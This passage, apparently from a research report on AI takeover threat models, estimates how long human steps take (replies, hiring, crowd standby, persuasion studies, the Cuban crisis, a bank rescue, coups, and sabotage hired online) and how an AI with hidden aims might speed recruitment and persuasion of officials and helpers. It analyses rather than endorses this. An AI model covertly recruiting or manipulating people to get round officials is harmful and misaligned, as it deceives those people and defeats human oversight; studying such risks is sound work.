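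Employers can now infer less about a worker from a quick application. Galdin and Silbert found that an application tailored to the job predicted successful completion before ChatGPT, but not afterwards. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the link between a tailored cover letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52 per cent after the site introduced its writing tool, and that employers gave more weight to workers' past jobs. An AI that hires people in this way gets its first offers almost at once, but it may need a round or two to find out which of them to trust.

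The employer then has to choose someone. Cui and colleagues counted an average of 50.8 applications per job in their sample of 114,244 jobs from 2023. The 282,789 applicants won an average of 0.11 jobs each, or about 31,000 jobs in total, which is 27 per cent of the sample. So in most cases the employer hired none of the many people willing to do the work. An AI could compare fifty applications in seconds, so it might remove much of the delay on the employer's side.

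A worker who gets an offer on Freelancer.com has 46 hours to accept it, and the site treats silence as a refusal. Most workers accept their offers. The 46 hours are a limit, not a measured wait, but they mean that a worker who applies in 26 seconds does not have to start work straight away.

Other platforms remove the selection step. On Timee, a Japanese app for single shifts in shops, restaurants and warehouses, a business posts a shift and the app completes the match and the contract automatically, without interviews or formal applications. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports that more than seven million people had registered by 2024, over a tenth of Japan's labour force. The business still has to wait for someone to take the shift and for the shift to begin. Standby pay might shorten the wait for someone to take the shift, but not the work itself.

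A job post may attract no applicants. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026) found applications on only 404 of 779 listings on RentAHuman, where AI agents post some of the listings. Some of the others may have been too new to attract applications.

### Ordinary employment

Applications for permanent jobs also come early. Fradkin found that people were more likely to apply for a job advertised on Facebook in the ad's first few days than after five days. He adds that many people could do those jobs, while a search for a chief executive may take half a year.

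In *Application Flows*, Davis and Samaniego de la Parra (2024) studied 125 million applications made between 2012 and 2017 on Dice.com, an American site for technical jobs. Of these, 45 per cent went to jobs advertised within the previous 48 hours. Advertisements stayed up for a median of seven days and a mean of 9.4 days. About a fifth of them attracted no applicants.

Filling the job took much longer. Davis and Samaniego de la Parra calculated from a government survey that the average vacancy in the information sector, the closest match to the jobs on Dice, lasted 40.2 days. If the two averages are comparable, roughly 31 of those days came after the employer stopped taking applications. In that time the employer reads applications, interviews candidates, chooses one, negotiates and waits for an answer.

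More applicants would therefore not save much time. Advertisements that drew two standard deviations more applicants than similar ones came down in about half the time, but that affects only the first nine days or so. A fast AI could read the applications and choose whom to interview almost at once, but candidates would still need to find time for an interview, compare the offer with others and decide whether to leave their job. The 31 days include delays by both employers and candidates, and the averages do not separate them.

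These times also vary with the economy. The average job vacancy in the United States lasted 18.6 days in July 2009, just after a deep recession, and 39.3 days in September 2018. When fewer people need work, an AI hiring people would probably have to wait longer, as other employers do.

### Why a request from an AI might take longer

Most of these times cover only the people who responded. If someone answers a quarter of their messages, the median message never gets an answer, however fast the replies are. Asking ten people gives a 40 per cent chance of at least one answer if each replies to 5 per cent of messages, as on the busiest days in the Yahoo data. A serious personal request should be more likely to get an answer, since the low rates include junk mail.

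The records also mix important messages with trivial ones. The most common reply length in the Yahoo data was five words, and the two-minute reply times probably include many messages that took little thought, such as "Yes, see you at eight." Longer replies took longer to arrive, so an AI that asks an official to read a document and take responsibility for a decision should not expect an answer in 47 minutes.

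How quickly people respond also depends on who is asking. The Yahoo users already knew each other, and the employers in Galdin and Silbert's sample had verified their identities and paid at least one worker on the site. A stranger, or an AI whose motives are unclear, might wait longer or get no answer. An AI could occasionally get faster responses if people are curious about it or it pays unusually well. Some of the data are also old, and people who now read e-mail mostly on their phones may answer faster than they did in 2015.

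These records are most informative about small paid tasks and everyday questions. None of them covers an official deciding whether to grant a permit, or an ally deciding whether to trust an AI. The table lists the main intervals in order of length.

| Human step | Typical time | Spread, or share with no response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking a link after opening a deceptive e-mail | 21 s (median) | Over 98% never click | Verizon; Ucar |
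| First answer in a public developers' chat | 220 s (mean) | 80% within 343 s | *A First Look at Developers' Live Chat on Gitter* |
| Applying for a freelance coding job after it appears | 8.8 min (median) | Mean 210 min | Galdin and Silbert |
| Writing again to a chatbot | 16 min on Grok, 26 min on ChatGPT (means) | 82% do not write again after the first reply | *ShareChat*; *Worth the Wait?* |
| Replying to e-mail from a regular correspondent | 47 min (median) | Mean 19 h; over 90% of replies within a day; 75% to over 95% of all incoming e-mail gets no reply | Kooti and colleagues |
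| Accepting a freelance job offer | 46 h at most | Most accept | Galdin and Silbert |
| Finishing a freelance coding job | A few hours or days | About 73% of jobs in a similar sample led to no hire | Galdin and Silbert; Cui and colleagues |
| Taking applications for a technical job | 7 days (median) | Mean 9.4 days; about 20% of advertisements get no applicants | Davis and Samaniego de la Parra |
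| Filling a job in the information sector | 40 days (mean) | 19 to 39 days across all sectors, depending on the year | Davis and Samaniego de la Parra |

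## Experiments on payment, standby and persuasion

Ordinary reply times indicate how long an AI would wait if it did nothing to get faster replies. Experimenters have tried to shorten these waits with higher pay, standby arrangements, rewards that spread from friend to friend, and AI systems that try to persuade people themselves. They have cut some waits from minutes to seconds, but have had less success in speeding up the work that follows. Few of the experiments have asked much of people.

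### What a higher fee changes

If the AI doubles the fee for measuring the desk, more people may accept the job. A worker who would have accepted anyway may put it ahead of her other errands, and may also do it faster, for instance by taking a taxi instead of the bus.

The best evidence is on whether people accept tasks. In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They paid people a fixed amount per task and let them stop whenever they liked. One task was to put traffic camera pictures in the right order. People who were paid more per task did more tasks, but their work was no more accurate. The better-paid people also thought their work was worth more, which may be why the extra money did not make them try harder.

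Workers' greater willingness would help an AI that needs two hundred desks measured, because each worker might measure several. If the AI needs one desk measured, greater willingness helps only if it brings the first worker sooner. That may save little time, because a typical application for a freelance coding job already arrives within nine minutes.

Persuading a worker to put the job first could save much more time, since in Barabási's model the tasks that people rank lowest wait the longest. Mason and Watts did not test this, because their workers already had the task in front of them.

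A deadline can also stop people from putting a task off. *Real-time On-Demand Crowd-powered Entity Extraction* (2017) describes "fleeting tasks", which disappear from Mechanical Turk after a short time, such as 60 seconds, so workers cannot save them for later. The requester may have to post a task several times before anyone takes it. A short deadline works when thousands of people could do the job, but it would do little to hurry the only official who can sign a permit.

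Whether more money speeds up the work itself depends on the task. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) reports randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk in which bonuses for good work improved quality only in tasks where extra effort could produce a better result. A similar limit probably applies to speed. Money can't make cells in a laboratory dish divide faster, but a bonus may persuade someone to skip a break, and a taxi fare may take ten minutes off a journey.

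### Paying people to wait

Standby pay shortens the wait before the work starts. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested it on Mechanical Turk in *Crowds in Two Seconds* (2011), under the name of the retainer model:

1. A worker accepts a small job that begins with waiting. She leaves the page open and does other tasks in the meantime.
2. When a request arrives, the page alerts her.
3. She returns to the page and does the task.
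4. The system recruits someone else to take her place on standby.

When workers had waited no more than ten minutes, about half of them responded within two seconds of the alert, and about three quarters within three. Standby cost roughly half a cent per worker per minute, or 30 cents an hour. Workers could accept so little because they were free to earn money elsewhere while they waited. The follow-up paper *Analytic Methods for Optimizing Realtime Crowdsourcing* (2012) reported that crowds on standby could complete a vote in five seconds.

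The follow-up uses queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to balance waiting time against cost. Each request uses up one person on standby, and finding a replacement takes time. Let *a* be the average time needed to find a replacement, divided by the average gap between requests. If requests arrive at random and the system tries to keep *c* people on standby, the chance that a request finds nobody there is

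(a^c / c!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^c / c!)

This is Erlang's loss formula, which telephone engineers use to decide how many lines an exchange needs. Suppose a request arrives every four minutes on average and a replacement also takes four minutes to find, so that *a* is 1. With one person on standby, half of all requests arrive when nobody is available. With three people the share falls to 6 per cent, and with five to 0.3 per cent. On average one of the five places is empty, so the standby pay comes to about $1.20 an hour, or 8 cents per request.

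Standby costs less when requesters share a pool of workers. Ten requesters who each keep five places filled need fifty places, but a shared pool of twenty is enough to reduce failures to 0.2 per cent, because the ten rarely all need someone at the same moment. *Analytic Methods* proposes such pools and also describes recalling workers shortly before a request is due, so that they are already looking at the screen. This cut the response time to half a second.

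For the desk errand, standby would remove the 40 minutes the worker spent at lunch before she saw the request, cutting the total time from 95 minutes to about 55. She would still have to ask about the legs, travel to the shop and measure the desk.

Standby also requires the AI to foresee what kind of help it will need. Anyone with a screen can vote on a photograph, so a requester can hire voters before it knows which photograph they will see. But to have someone ready to measure a desk, the AI must guess the right town, and to have a notary ready, it must know that the plan will involve one. Standby is also expensive when the need is rare. Even at 30 cents an hour, keeping one place filled around the clock for a week costs about $50, which is a lot for a single measurement. A qualified professional would charge far more to keep the time free, and an official who accepted standby pay from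 an applicant would usually be taking a bribe.

In laboratory tests, the system with fleeting tasks recruited workers whenever a user wrote to a chatbot, and they picked out the important words in the message. This took 5 to 8 seconds, well under the average gap of 24 seconds between turns in instant messaging. Few real-time crowds have been used outside the laboratory. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (2017) describes an exception, VizWiz, a 2010 app that let blind people send a picture and a question to crowd workers. It had helped answer more than 100,000 questions. To keep it affordable, its makers accepted longer waits and asked fewer workers each question. Another app, Be My Eyes, connects blind people with volunteers, which avoids paying wages but depends on a volunteer being available.

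### Ten balloons and five faces

Standby pay is of little use when nobody knows who will be in the right place. A requester can instead try to reach enough people that one is already there. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in its Network Challenge. On 5 December 2009 it put up ten red weather balloons at undisclosed public sites across the continental United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did so in 8 hours and 52 minutes.

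*Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010) describes the MIT team's reward scheme, which set aside $4,000 for each balloon. The finder would get $2,000, whoever had invited the finder would get $1,000, whoever had invited that person would get $500, and so on. Because the payments halve at each step, their total stays below $4,000 however long the chain. *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles* (2019), which applies the idea to a contest for innovations, argues that the scheme spreads news so widely because it gives people a reason to tell more than just the friends who might do the task themselves, as an ordinary referral reward does. It also gives them a reason to tell someone who merely knows such a person.

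The nine hours do not include preparation. DARPA had announced the contest on 29 October, and by the day of the contest about 350,000 people were taking part, if only by being ready to report a balloon they happened to see. The MIT team heard about the contest only a few days beforehand and recruited almost 4,400 people in the last 36 hours or so before the start. Counting from the team's first planning, the search took days, which is still very quick for one covering the whole country.

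Pickard and colleagues measured the time between a person's sign-up and the sign-ups of those they had invited. The waits followed an exponential pattern, without the heavy tail of very long waits that is common in e-mail. The researchers suggested that the reward might be responsible. The deadline is another possible explanation, because anyone who took two weeks to decide would have missed the contest and been absent from the data. Excluding those who joined alone and recruited nobody, 56 per cent of participants brought in no one else, compared with 91 per cent in an earlier newsletter campaign that offered a lottery prize.

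Many of the sightings were false. *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge* puts the number that the MIT team received at more than 200, of which 30 to 40 were accurate. Galen Pickard gave a lower rate of error to MIT News, saying that about half were inaccurate. He added that members of rival teams had enjoyed sending false ones. The MIT team looked for signs of invention:

- Honest witnesses described a place in slightly different ways, by its address or a nearby landmark, while fake reports of one balloon tended to match exactly.
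- One report of a balloon in Florida came from an internet address near Los Angeles.
- Faked photographs lacked the DARPA banner and the attendant, neither of which DARPA had announced.

People did this checking by hand. An AI could do most of it in seconds, but some reports can be settled only by someone on the spot. The runner-up, a team from the Georgia Tech Research Institute, spoke when possible to the person who had seen the balloon, and otherwise phoned nearby businesses, some of which helped while others dismissed the request.

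The Georgia Tech team located nine balloons within nine hours, but nobody told it about the tenth, in Katy, Texas. It had recruited for three weeks and promised the prize to charity, and its network grew to about 1,400 people, far fewer than MIT's. It had also asked a large shipping company to let drivers look out for balloons, but the company declined, partly out of concern for their safety, and that single refusal ruled out the whole network of drivers. A third team, from several universities, signed up observers in advance, but only a handful took part on the day and they found a single balloon. People who promise early to help therefore can't be relied on to do so later.

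About 4,000 teams entered the contest. DARPA considered 50 to 100 of them serious, and only MIT's team found every balloon. Its nine hours was the best result of all the teams, so an AI that tried the same thing once would probably do worse.

The targets moved in the Tag Challenge, held on 31 March 2012. Five actors playing thieves followed set routes around Stockholm, London, Bratislava, New York and Washington for twelve hours, and teams had to photograph them using only a mug shot of each, released at eight that morning. Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues (2013) report in *Targeted social mobilization in a global manhunt* that their team won by finding three of the five. It used the same kind of reward, and none of its members was based in any of the cities. The organisers had announced the contest two months in advance, but two of the targets still got away, so a plan that needed all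 five would have failed.

As the day approached, people became more selective about whom they told. A growing share of the Twitter messages about the contest named a particular user instead of addressing everybody, and more of those users lived in the target cities. By the end, about 46 per cent of messages were reaching a target city in this way. Rutherford and colleagues calculated that only 5 per cent would have done so if messages had spread at random along the world's air routes. An AI that recruits people this way does not need to know who lives in Bratislava, because some of the people it contacts will know someone there.

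*Homophily and the Speed of Social Mobilization* (2014) studied a similar contest to find five "knights", mostly in British parks, and found that people joined faster when their recruiter lived in the same area. Local contacts may therefore save time both by being near the target and by responding sooner.

### Persuasion at reading speed

People needed little persuasion to report a red balloon. Allies and officials are harder to persuade, and an AI's speed could help it make its case.

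*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. In most of them, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

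The AI systems moved opinion by about 14 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, moved it by 8.3 points. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them review their earlier conversations, see what the AI would have written in their place and practise against it. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

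Even with prizes of up to £1,000 on offer, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words. The AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the AI take 92 seconds and write about as briefly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. The researchers suggest that the AI normally wins by fitting more claims into the conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims at full speed and 12 under the restriction. False claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones. Because the restriction changed both the speed and the length of the messages, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

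The AI used its speed to say more, but the conversations still moved at a human pace. A typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. An adult who reads 240 words a minute needs more than seven minutes just to read six messages of the AI's average length. The AI accounted for only a few seconds of the 14 minutes, so a faster model would save almost no time.

The researchers had also removed most of the usual waiting. They paid participants about £12 an hour, held the conversations during fixed four-hour periods, and ended any conversation in which one side was silent for four minutes, so participants were in effect on standby. Kooti and colleagues found that regular e-mail correspondents waited a mean of 19 hours for a reply. At that pace, six replies would have taken nearly five days.

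An AI can hold such conversations with thousands of people at once, while participants assigned to a human could start only when a persuader was free. Each person still needs about 15 minutes to read and answer.

### How quickly persuasion fades

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether an AI could persuade people to donate money. After a conversation of about ten minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The researchers later recontacted participants from all the experiments.

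| Persuader and aim | Effect right after the conversation | Effect months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI, opinion on a policy | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| People, opinion on a policy | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, too small to tell from zero |
| AI, donation | 21.3 pence more | None detectable after about 4.5 months |
| Canvassers, donation | 6.6 pence more | None detectable after about 4.5 months |

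The opinion figures cover only the conversations that participants rated again, so they differ slightly from the averages for everyone. The later donation figure refers to a new decision about a second £1, since people had already given away the first.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained after one month. The two studies used different AI models, but together they suggest that much of the fading happens in the first few weeks. An AI that wins over an ally in 14 minutes and then waits three months for a permit may therefore have to persuade the ally again before the work can start. Repeated conversations might maintain or even strengthen the effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question to future research.

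### From agreeing to acting

An ally can agree with the AI without acting for it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both agreement and action. Participants talked with an AI system for an average of seven minutes about a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. To sign, they had to go to a separate website, enter a name and e-mail address, and agree to receive e-mails from the organisation. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

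Across 15 combinations of model and prompt, the AI's effect on people's opinions had almost no correlation (0.05) with its effect on whether they signed a petition. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. An AI that needs people to act quickly would therefore do better to look for those who already share its aim than to persuade those who don't. This may not be possible when it needs a permit, because the office that issues it may have no one who shares that aim.

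The effect was much weaker when the request took effort. Participants could click on the screen up to 100 times to raise more money for the organisation. The AI conversation added an average of 2.3 clicks, and this gain was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions. Clicks and signatures are hard to compare directly, but even 100 clicks take far less effort than a day's work.

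Sometimes people fail to act because they don't know what to do. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans on inflation and their spending, and let some of them talk with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. The assistant generally advised them to cut back. The advice changed how their expectations affected both their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of economics largely unchanged. Someone who is already willing to act may therefore need only a short, practical instruction, which a fast AI can write immediately.

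### Getting someone to listen

All these conversations took place in studies that people had agreed to join. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Paying participants ensures that they receive the message.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had the ordinary chatbot plus, at the end, one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the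 single open conversation moved it by 21.

Covert arguments are not necessarily weaker than open ones of the same length, since the topic may have come up only rarely. But an AI that needs somebody's help would still have to wait for the subject to come up. Asking openly was much faster, but it also gives the person an obvious chance to refuse or to tell someone else, which would be a problem for an AI with something to hide.

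*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports no evidence of comparable effects outside such studies, although every political campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) also argues that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real-world influence. This argument is strongest for elections, where a campaign has to reach millions of people who are not paying attention. An AI that needs one warehouse manager's help has to get only her attention, and if she already works with it, she may read its messages as part of her job.

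### Requests that carry a risk or do harm

In most of these experiments, people had little to lose by complying. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested whether people follow an AI's advice when it is bad for them. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of people who chose the better one fell by almost 30 percentage points. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's own and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers paid to promote a fund were significantly less effective.

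These participants did not know that the advice was harmful. People can follow bad advice as quickly as good advice if they cannot tell the difference, so the experiment is weak evidence of how long someone would hesitate over a plainly dangerous request. None of the people in these experiments risked their job, an injury or a prison sentence by saying yes. They also decided alone, usually within minutes of the conversation.

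An official can often set a request aside to consult a lawyer or a colleague. The adviser adds at least one more response latency and may ask a question that starts another round. She can also examine the AI's claims one by one, without first spending 14 minutes reading 37 of them in quick succession. None of these experiments gave participants such an adviser, so their results apply better to an official who answers a message at his desk than to one whose department reviews the request first.

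## Historical cases of officials and groups acting under time pressure

Experimenters cannot ask a president to decide about war or a stranger to commit arson, so evidence on such serious requests has to come from history and court cases. With dated records, we can separate the time people spent learning of a matter, deliberating, securing other people's agreement, and acting. How much time a fast AI could save depends on how long each stage takes.

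### Cuba, October 1962

An American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962. President Kennedy learned of the missiles about two days later. *Cuban Missile Crisis October 16, 1962*, from JFK: The Last Speech, quotes Robert Kennedy's recollection that his brother phoned him shortly after nine on the morning of the 16th and said only that they were facing great trouble.

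Deliberation took four more days. According to Atomic Archive's *Timeline of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, President Kennedy convened a committee of advisers on 16 October. On the 18th he received the Soviet foreign minister, who denied that there were Soviet weapons in Cuba, and on the 19th he met his defence secretary and military chiefs. He chose a naval blockade on the 20th and reaffirmed the choice the next day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*.

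Securing agreement took another three days. Kennedy announced the blockade on television on the 22nd, and the Organization of American States endorsed it on the 23rd (Dickinson College timeline). The blockade began at ten the next morning (*JFK: The Last Speech*).

Moscow's answer took four more days. On the 27th Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador in secret and told him that the United States would soon remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, though not as part of any public deal. The next morning the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. The Office of the Historian's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, a State Department history, notes that the blockade lasted until 20 November because the Soviets had not yet agreed to remove their bombers as well, and that the Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963.

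During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy had a deadline because the missiles would be far more dangerous once the sites were ready to fire. He also had few people to persuade. *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4* (University of Virginia Press) describes a president and a close circle of advisers. Pentagon notes and calendars published in the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) show officials working around the clock.

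During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy at first favoured air strikes but moved to a blockade over four days, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Had he been forced to choose on the first day, he might well have ordered the strikes. An adviser who set out every option within the first hour would not necessarily have brought the decision forward, because people need time to change their minds. An AI that wants a considered decision from an official has to allow for that time.

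The Cuban missile crisis is famous partly because it ended well. American historians of foreign relations ranked Kennedy's handling of it the country's tenth-best foreign policy decision. Its thirteen days are therefore a poor guide to how long governments usually take to settle hard questions, most of which have no deadline and never reach the president.

### A bank rescue in one weekend

On the evening of Thursday 9 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, which served many technology firms, was failing. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures American bank deposits up to $250,000, and many of the bank's customers had far more than that. If they lost the uninsured money, customers of other banks might rush to withdraw their own.

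A 1991 law let the government protect the larger deposits too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2024), at least two thirds of the FDIC's board and of the board of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, first had to recommend it in writing. The Treasury Secretary then had to consult the president and decide.

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later reconstructed the weekend:

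- On Thursday evening the heads of the three agencies began to discuss informally whether the failure would spread.
- California's regulator closed the bank at 11:15 on Friday morning. That afternoon the FDIC learned that a second bank, Signature, was in trouble.
- Staff at the FDIC and the Federal Reserve started work on the written recommendations on Saturday.
- The Federal Reserve's board met to approve its recommendation at 1:30 on Sunday afternoon, and the FDIC's board approved its own between 5:00 and 5:20.
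- The Treasury Secretary gave her approval at 5:56, and the agencies announced the decision at 6:15.
- Both banks opened for normal business on Monday under FDIC control.

| Stage | Cuba, 1962 | Bank rescue, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 2 days | Less than a day |
| Deliberating | 4 days | About 2 days |
| Securing agreement | 3 days | 4 h 26 min |
| Acting | Blockade in force the next day; Khrushchev gave way 4 days later | Announcement after 19 min; banks open the next morning |

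The boundaries between stages are approximate, because people were still deliberating while they sought agreement. For the banks, the third row covers the four and a half hours from the start of the Federal Reserve's meeting to the Treasury Secretary's approval. Most of that time was spent waiting for the FDIC's board. The Treasury had both written recommendations by 5:45, and the Secretary approved them within about eleven minutes.

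An AI could have drafted the recommendations in minutes on Friday, which might have saved a day of staff work but might not have brought the decision forward by as much. The FDIC was trying to sell Silicon Valley Bank that weekend, and bids were due at 3:30 on Sunday afternoon, Washington time. The FDIC's board met an hour and a half later. If the board wanted to know first whether a private buyer would take the bank, it would have had to wait for the bids even if the paperwork had been ready sooner.

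The bids show coordination delay. Three potential buyers made offers, but two were invalid because the bidders' boards of directors had not approved them. Two government boards, by contrast, reached unanimous decisions that same weekend.

### What those officials had not managed in the previous months

The regulators had long known about problems at both banks. In late August 2022, Federal Reserve staff began drafting a formal agreement with Silicon Valley Bank about its weaknesses, and they had not finished it when the bank failed more than six months later. The FDIC told Signature's board in 2019 to improve its plans for a cash shortage, and the matter was still open in March 2023. On 11 March the FDIC told Signature that it intended to take formal enforcement action, and the bank failed the next day.

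These were largely the same agencies dealing with the same banks, so staff quality or organisation size cannot explain the difference in speed. GAO attributes the slower action to the supervisors' lack of urgency. Over the weekend they had a deadline that nobody could move, because customers would be able to withdraw money again on Monday morning.

The 1991 law also helped the agencies act quickly because it specified whose votes they needed and what those votes would permit. Detailed plans for the two banks contributed little. Silicon Valley Bank had submitted its first plan for an orderly closure in December 2022, but the plan did not list potential buyers, and the FDIC, which usually takes five or six months to review such plans, had not finished its review. Signature's first plan was not due until June.

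The law also postponed much of the scrutiny until after the decision. The Treasury wrote to Congress on Monday, and GAO has to review every such decision. GAO noted in its 2025 review that protecting all deposits may encourage banks and their customers to take more risks, because they may expect another rescue. The FDIC put the losses it absorbed at $16.7 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). Officials can decide within a weekend if they postpone such arguments, but a law or a superior has to allow them to.

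An AI that needs an official's signature would usually be in a situation like that of the unfinished agreement of August 2022. In both crises, the officials could see the emergency for themselves, so nobody outside the government had to persuade them that it was urgent. An outsider who asks for a quick decision without such an emergency can offer only its own claims, and an official has good reason to check them before acting.

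### Coups and the problem of guessing what others will do

People who plan a coup need agreement from many others but cannot ask for it openly. About half of all coups fail. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh tries to explain why some fail and others succeed, using 300 hours of interviews with participants and records of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000.

In *Seizing Power*, Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. The common view, as Sutton (2016) describes it in a review also titled *Seizing Power*, is that military leaders overthrow a government by using the force they command. But an officer who hears that a coup has begun usually cannot tell whether it will succeed, and he may be killed if he backs the losing side. Success therefore depends on communication and coordination among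 the security forces, according to the Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. This means an officer's decision depends less on a general's order than on what he believes the other officers will do.

A coup's success may depend on a small difference in how cautious one participant is. As a simplified example, suppose ten commanders will each join a coup once they see enough others join. The first needs to see none, the second one, the third two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs to see nine. The first joins, then the second, and eventually all ten. If the second commander is slightly more cautious and needs to see two others, the coup stops with one participant, even though the commanders have the same troops, weapons and orders.

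The example also shows why the decisive phase can be short. If each commander takes half an hour to find out what the others have done and make up his mind, ten commanders deciding one after another take five hours. If something convinces all ten at the same moment that the rest will join, they can decide simultaneously, in half an hour. Preparation may take months, since plotters have to work out whom they can approach, but once the coup is in the open, each officer watches the others and has to choose quickly.

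The coup attempt in Turkey in July 2016 had collapsed by the day after it began. Kenneth Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, recommended Singh's book while the attempt was, as far as he could tell, still going on. He was writing at 8:35 p.m. U.S. Eastern time, or 3:35 a.m. in Turkey, several hours after soldiers had closed bridges in Istanbul. Officers in Turkey had to choose a side during those hours, and many of them probably knew little more than he did.

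A fast AI could write to every officer in an army within a second, but each officer would still have to believe the message and believe that the others did too. An officer who receives an unexpected message from an unknown sender may decide that reporting it is safest. Singh's account therefore suggests that the AI's speed would help least with creating this shared belief, which a coup depends on most. Some writers on AI takeover, however, expect machines to replace the soldiers whose cooperation coups have needed until now.

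The failure rate of one half is probably too low for plots as a whole, because a list of coup attempts leaves out plots that were abandoned in discussion or that the police stopped before anyone acted. Some of those failed plots may have taken years.

### Saboteurs who work for strangers

The closest historical parallel to an AI that hires people for harmful work is a recent wave of sabotage in Europe. Governments and courts attribute much of it to Russia, whose agents hire people online and direct them from abroad. The organisers seldom meet the people they hire, and an AI would not meet its recruits either.

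In one case, six men received sentences in London in October 2025, most of them over a fire at a warehouse that handled aid for Ukraine. The judge's remarks in the Central Criminal Court's *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025) give the dates. How long the operation took depends on where one starts counting:

- Dylan Earl, the organiser in Britain, joined an online channel connected with the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, on 23 June 2023, about nine months before the fire.
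- A CNN report carried by KRDO has him receiving his first target within days of contacting a recruiting account. 6KBW College Hill's *First case under the National Security Act 2023 concludes*, a summary from a set of barristers, dates his recruitment to March 2024.
- On 20 March 2024 Earl offered the job to a contact, and by that night four more people, including a driver, had become involved. They set the fire after 11:30 p.m.

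Reaching agreement and acting on it took less than a day in total, so a faster organiser could have saved little time. The months before that are harder to interpret, because Earl may have done nothing about it for most of them.

The people who had ordered the fire criticised the clumsy work and apparently refused to pay the full fee. They also told Earl that they would have to approve the next fire in advance, including its time and place, which added a step to any further job. Earl and others were soon discussing a second plot, against a Russian dissident's businesses in London, but the police arrested Earl on 10 April, 21 days after the warehouse fire and before anyone had carried out the plot. They arrested two more of the men 29 and 30 days after the fire, and the last two only after 134 days.

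In a second London case, both the attacks and the arrests came faster. Within five days in May 2025, Roman Lavrynovych set fire to a car that had once belonged to the prime minister, Keir Starmer, and to the front doors of two houses connected with him. The Metropolitan Police's *Two men convicted of conspiracy to commit arson* (2026) dates his arrest to 13 May, the day after the last fire, and the arrests of two other men to 17 and 19 May.

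The first of these fires nearly failed because of the helper. The judge found in the Central Criminal Court's *Sentencing Remarks R v Lavrynovych Ors* (2026) that the helper had agreed to come along without knowing what the job was. When he realised, he filmed for two seconds, put the phone down and ran off. A jury later acquitted him of conspiracy. The anonymous client sent Lavrynovych back the next day for more film, but the car had gone by then, and Lavrynovych received no payment. The persuasion experiments could not show how people respond when they discover that a request is plainly dangerous, but in this case the helper refused within seconds.

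The judge also accepted that nobody had intended three fires at the start and that the plan changed with the client's requests. So the client worked in rounds, at least two of which included a bus journey across London at night.

### How often such jobs fail, and who gets caught

Two cases that ended in convictions cannot show what usually happens. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, and GLOBSEC, a think tank in Bratislava, keep a list of incidents. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Criminal Army Strikes Europe From Within in a Wave of Attacks* reports the list's first count, which runs to July 2025 and includes 110 incidents. The participants carried out 89 of them, and the authorities foiled 21.

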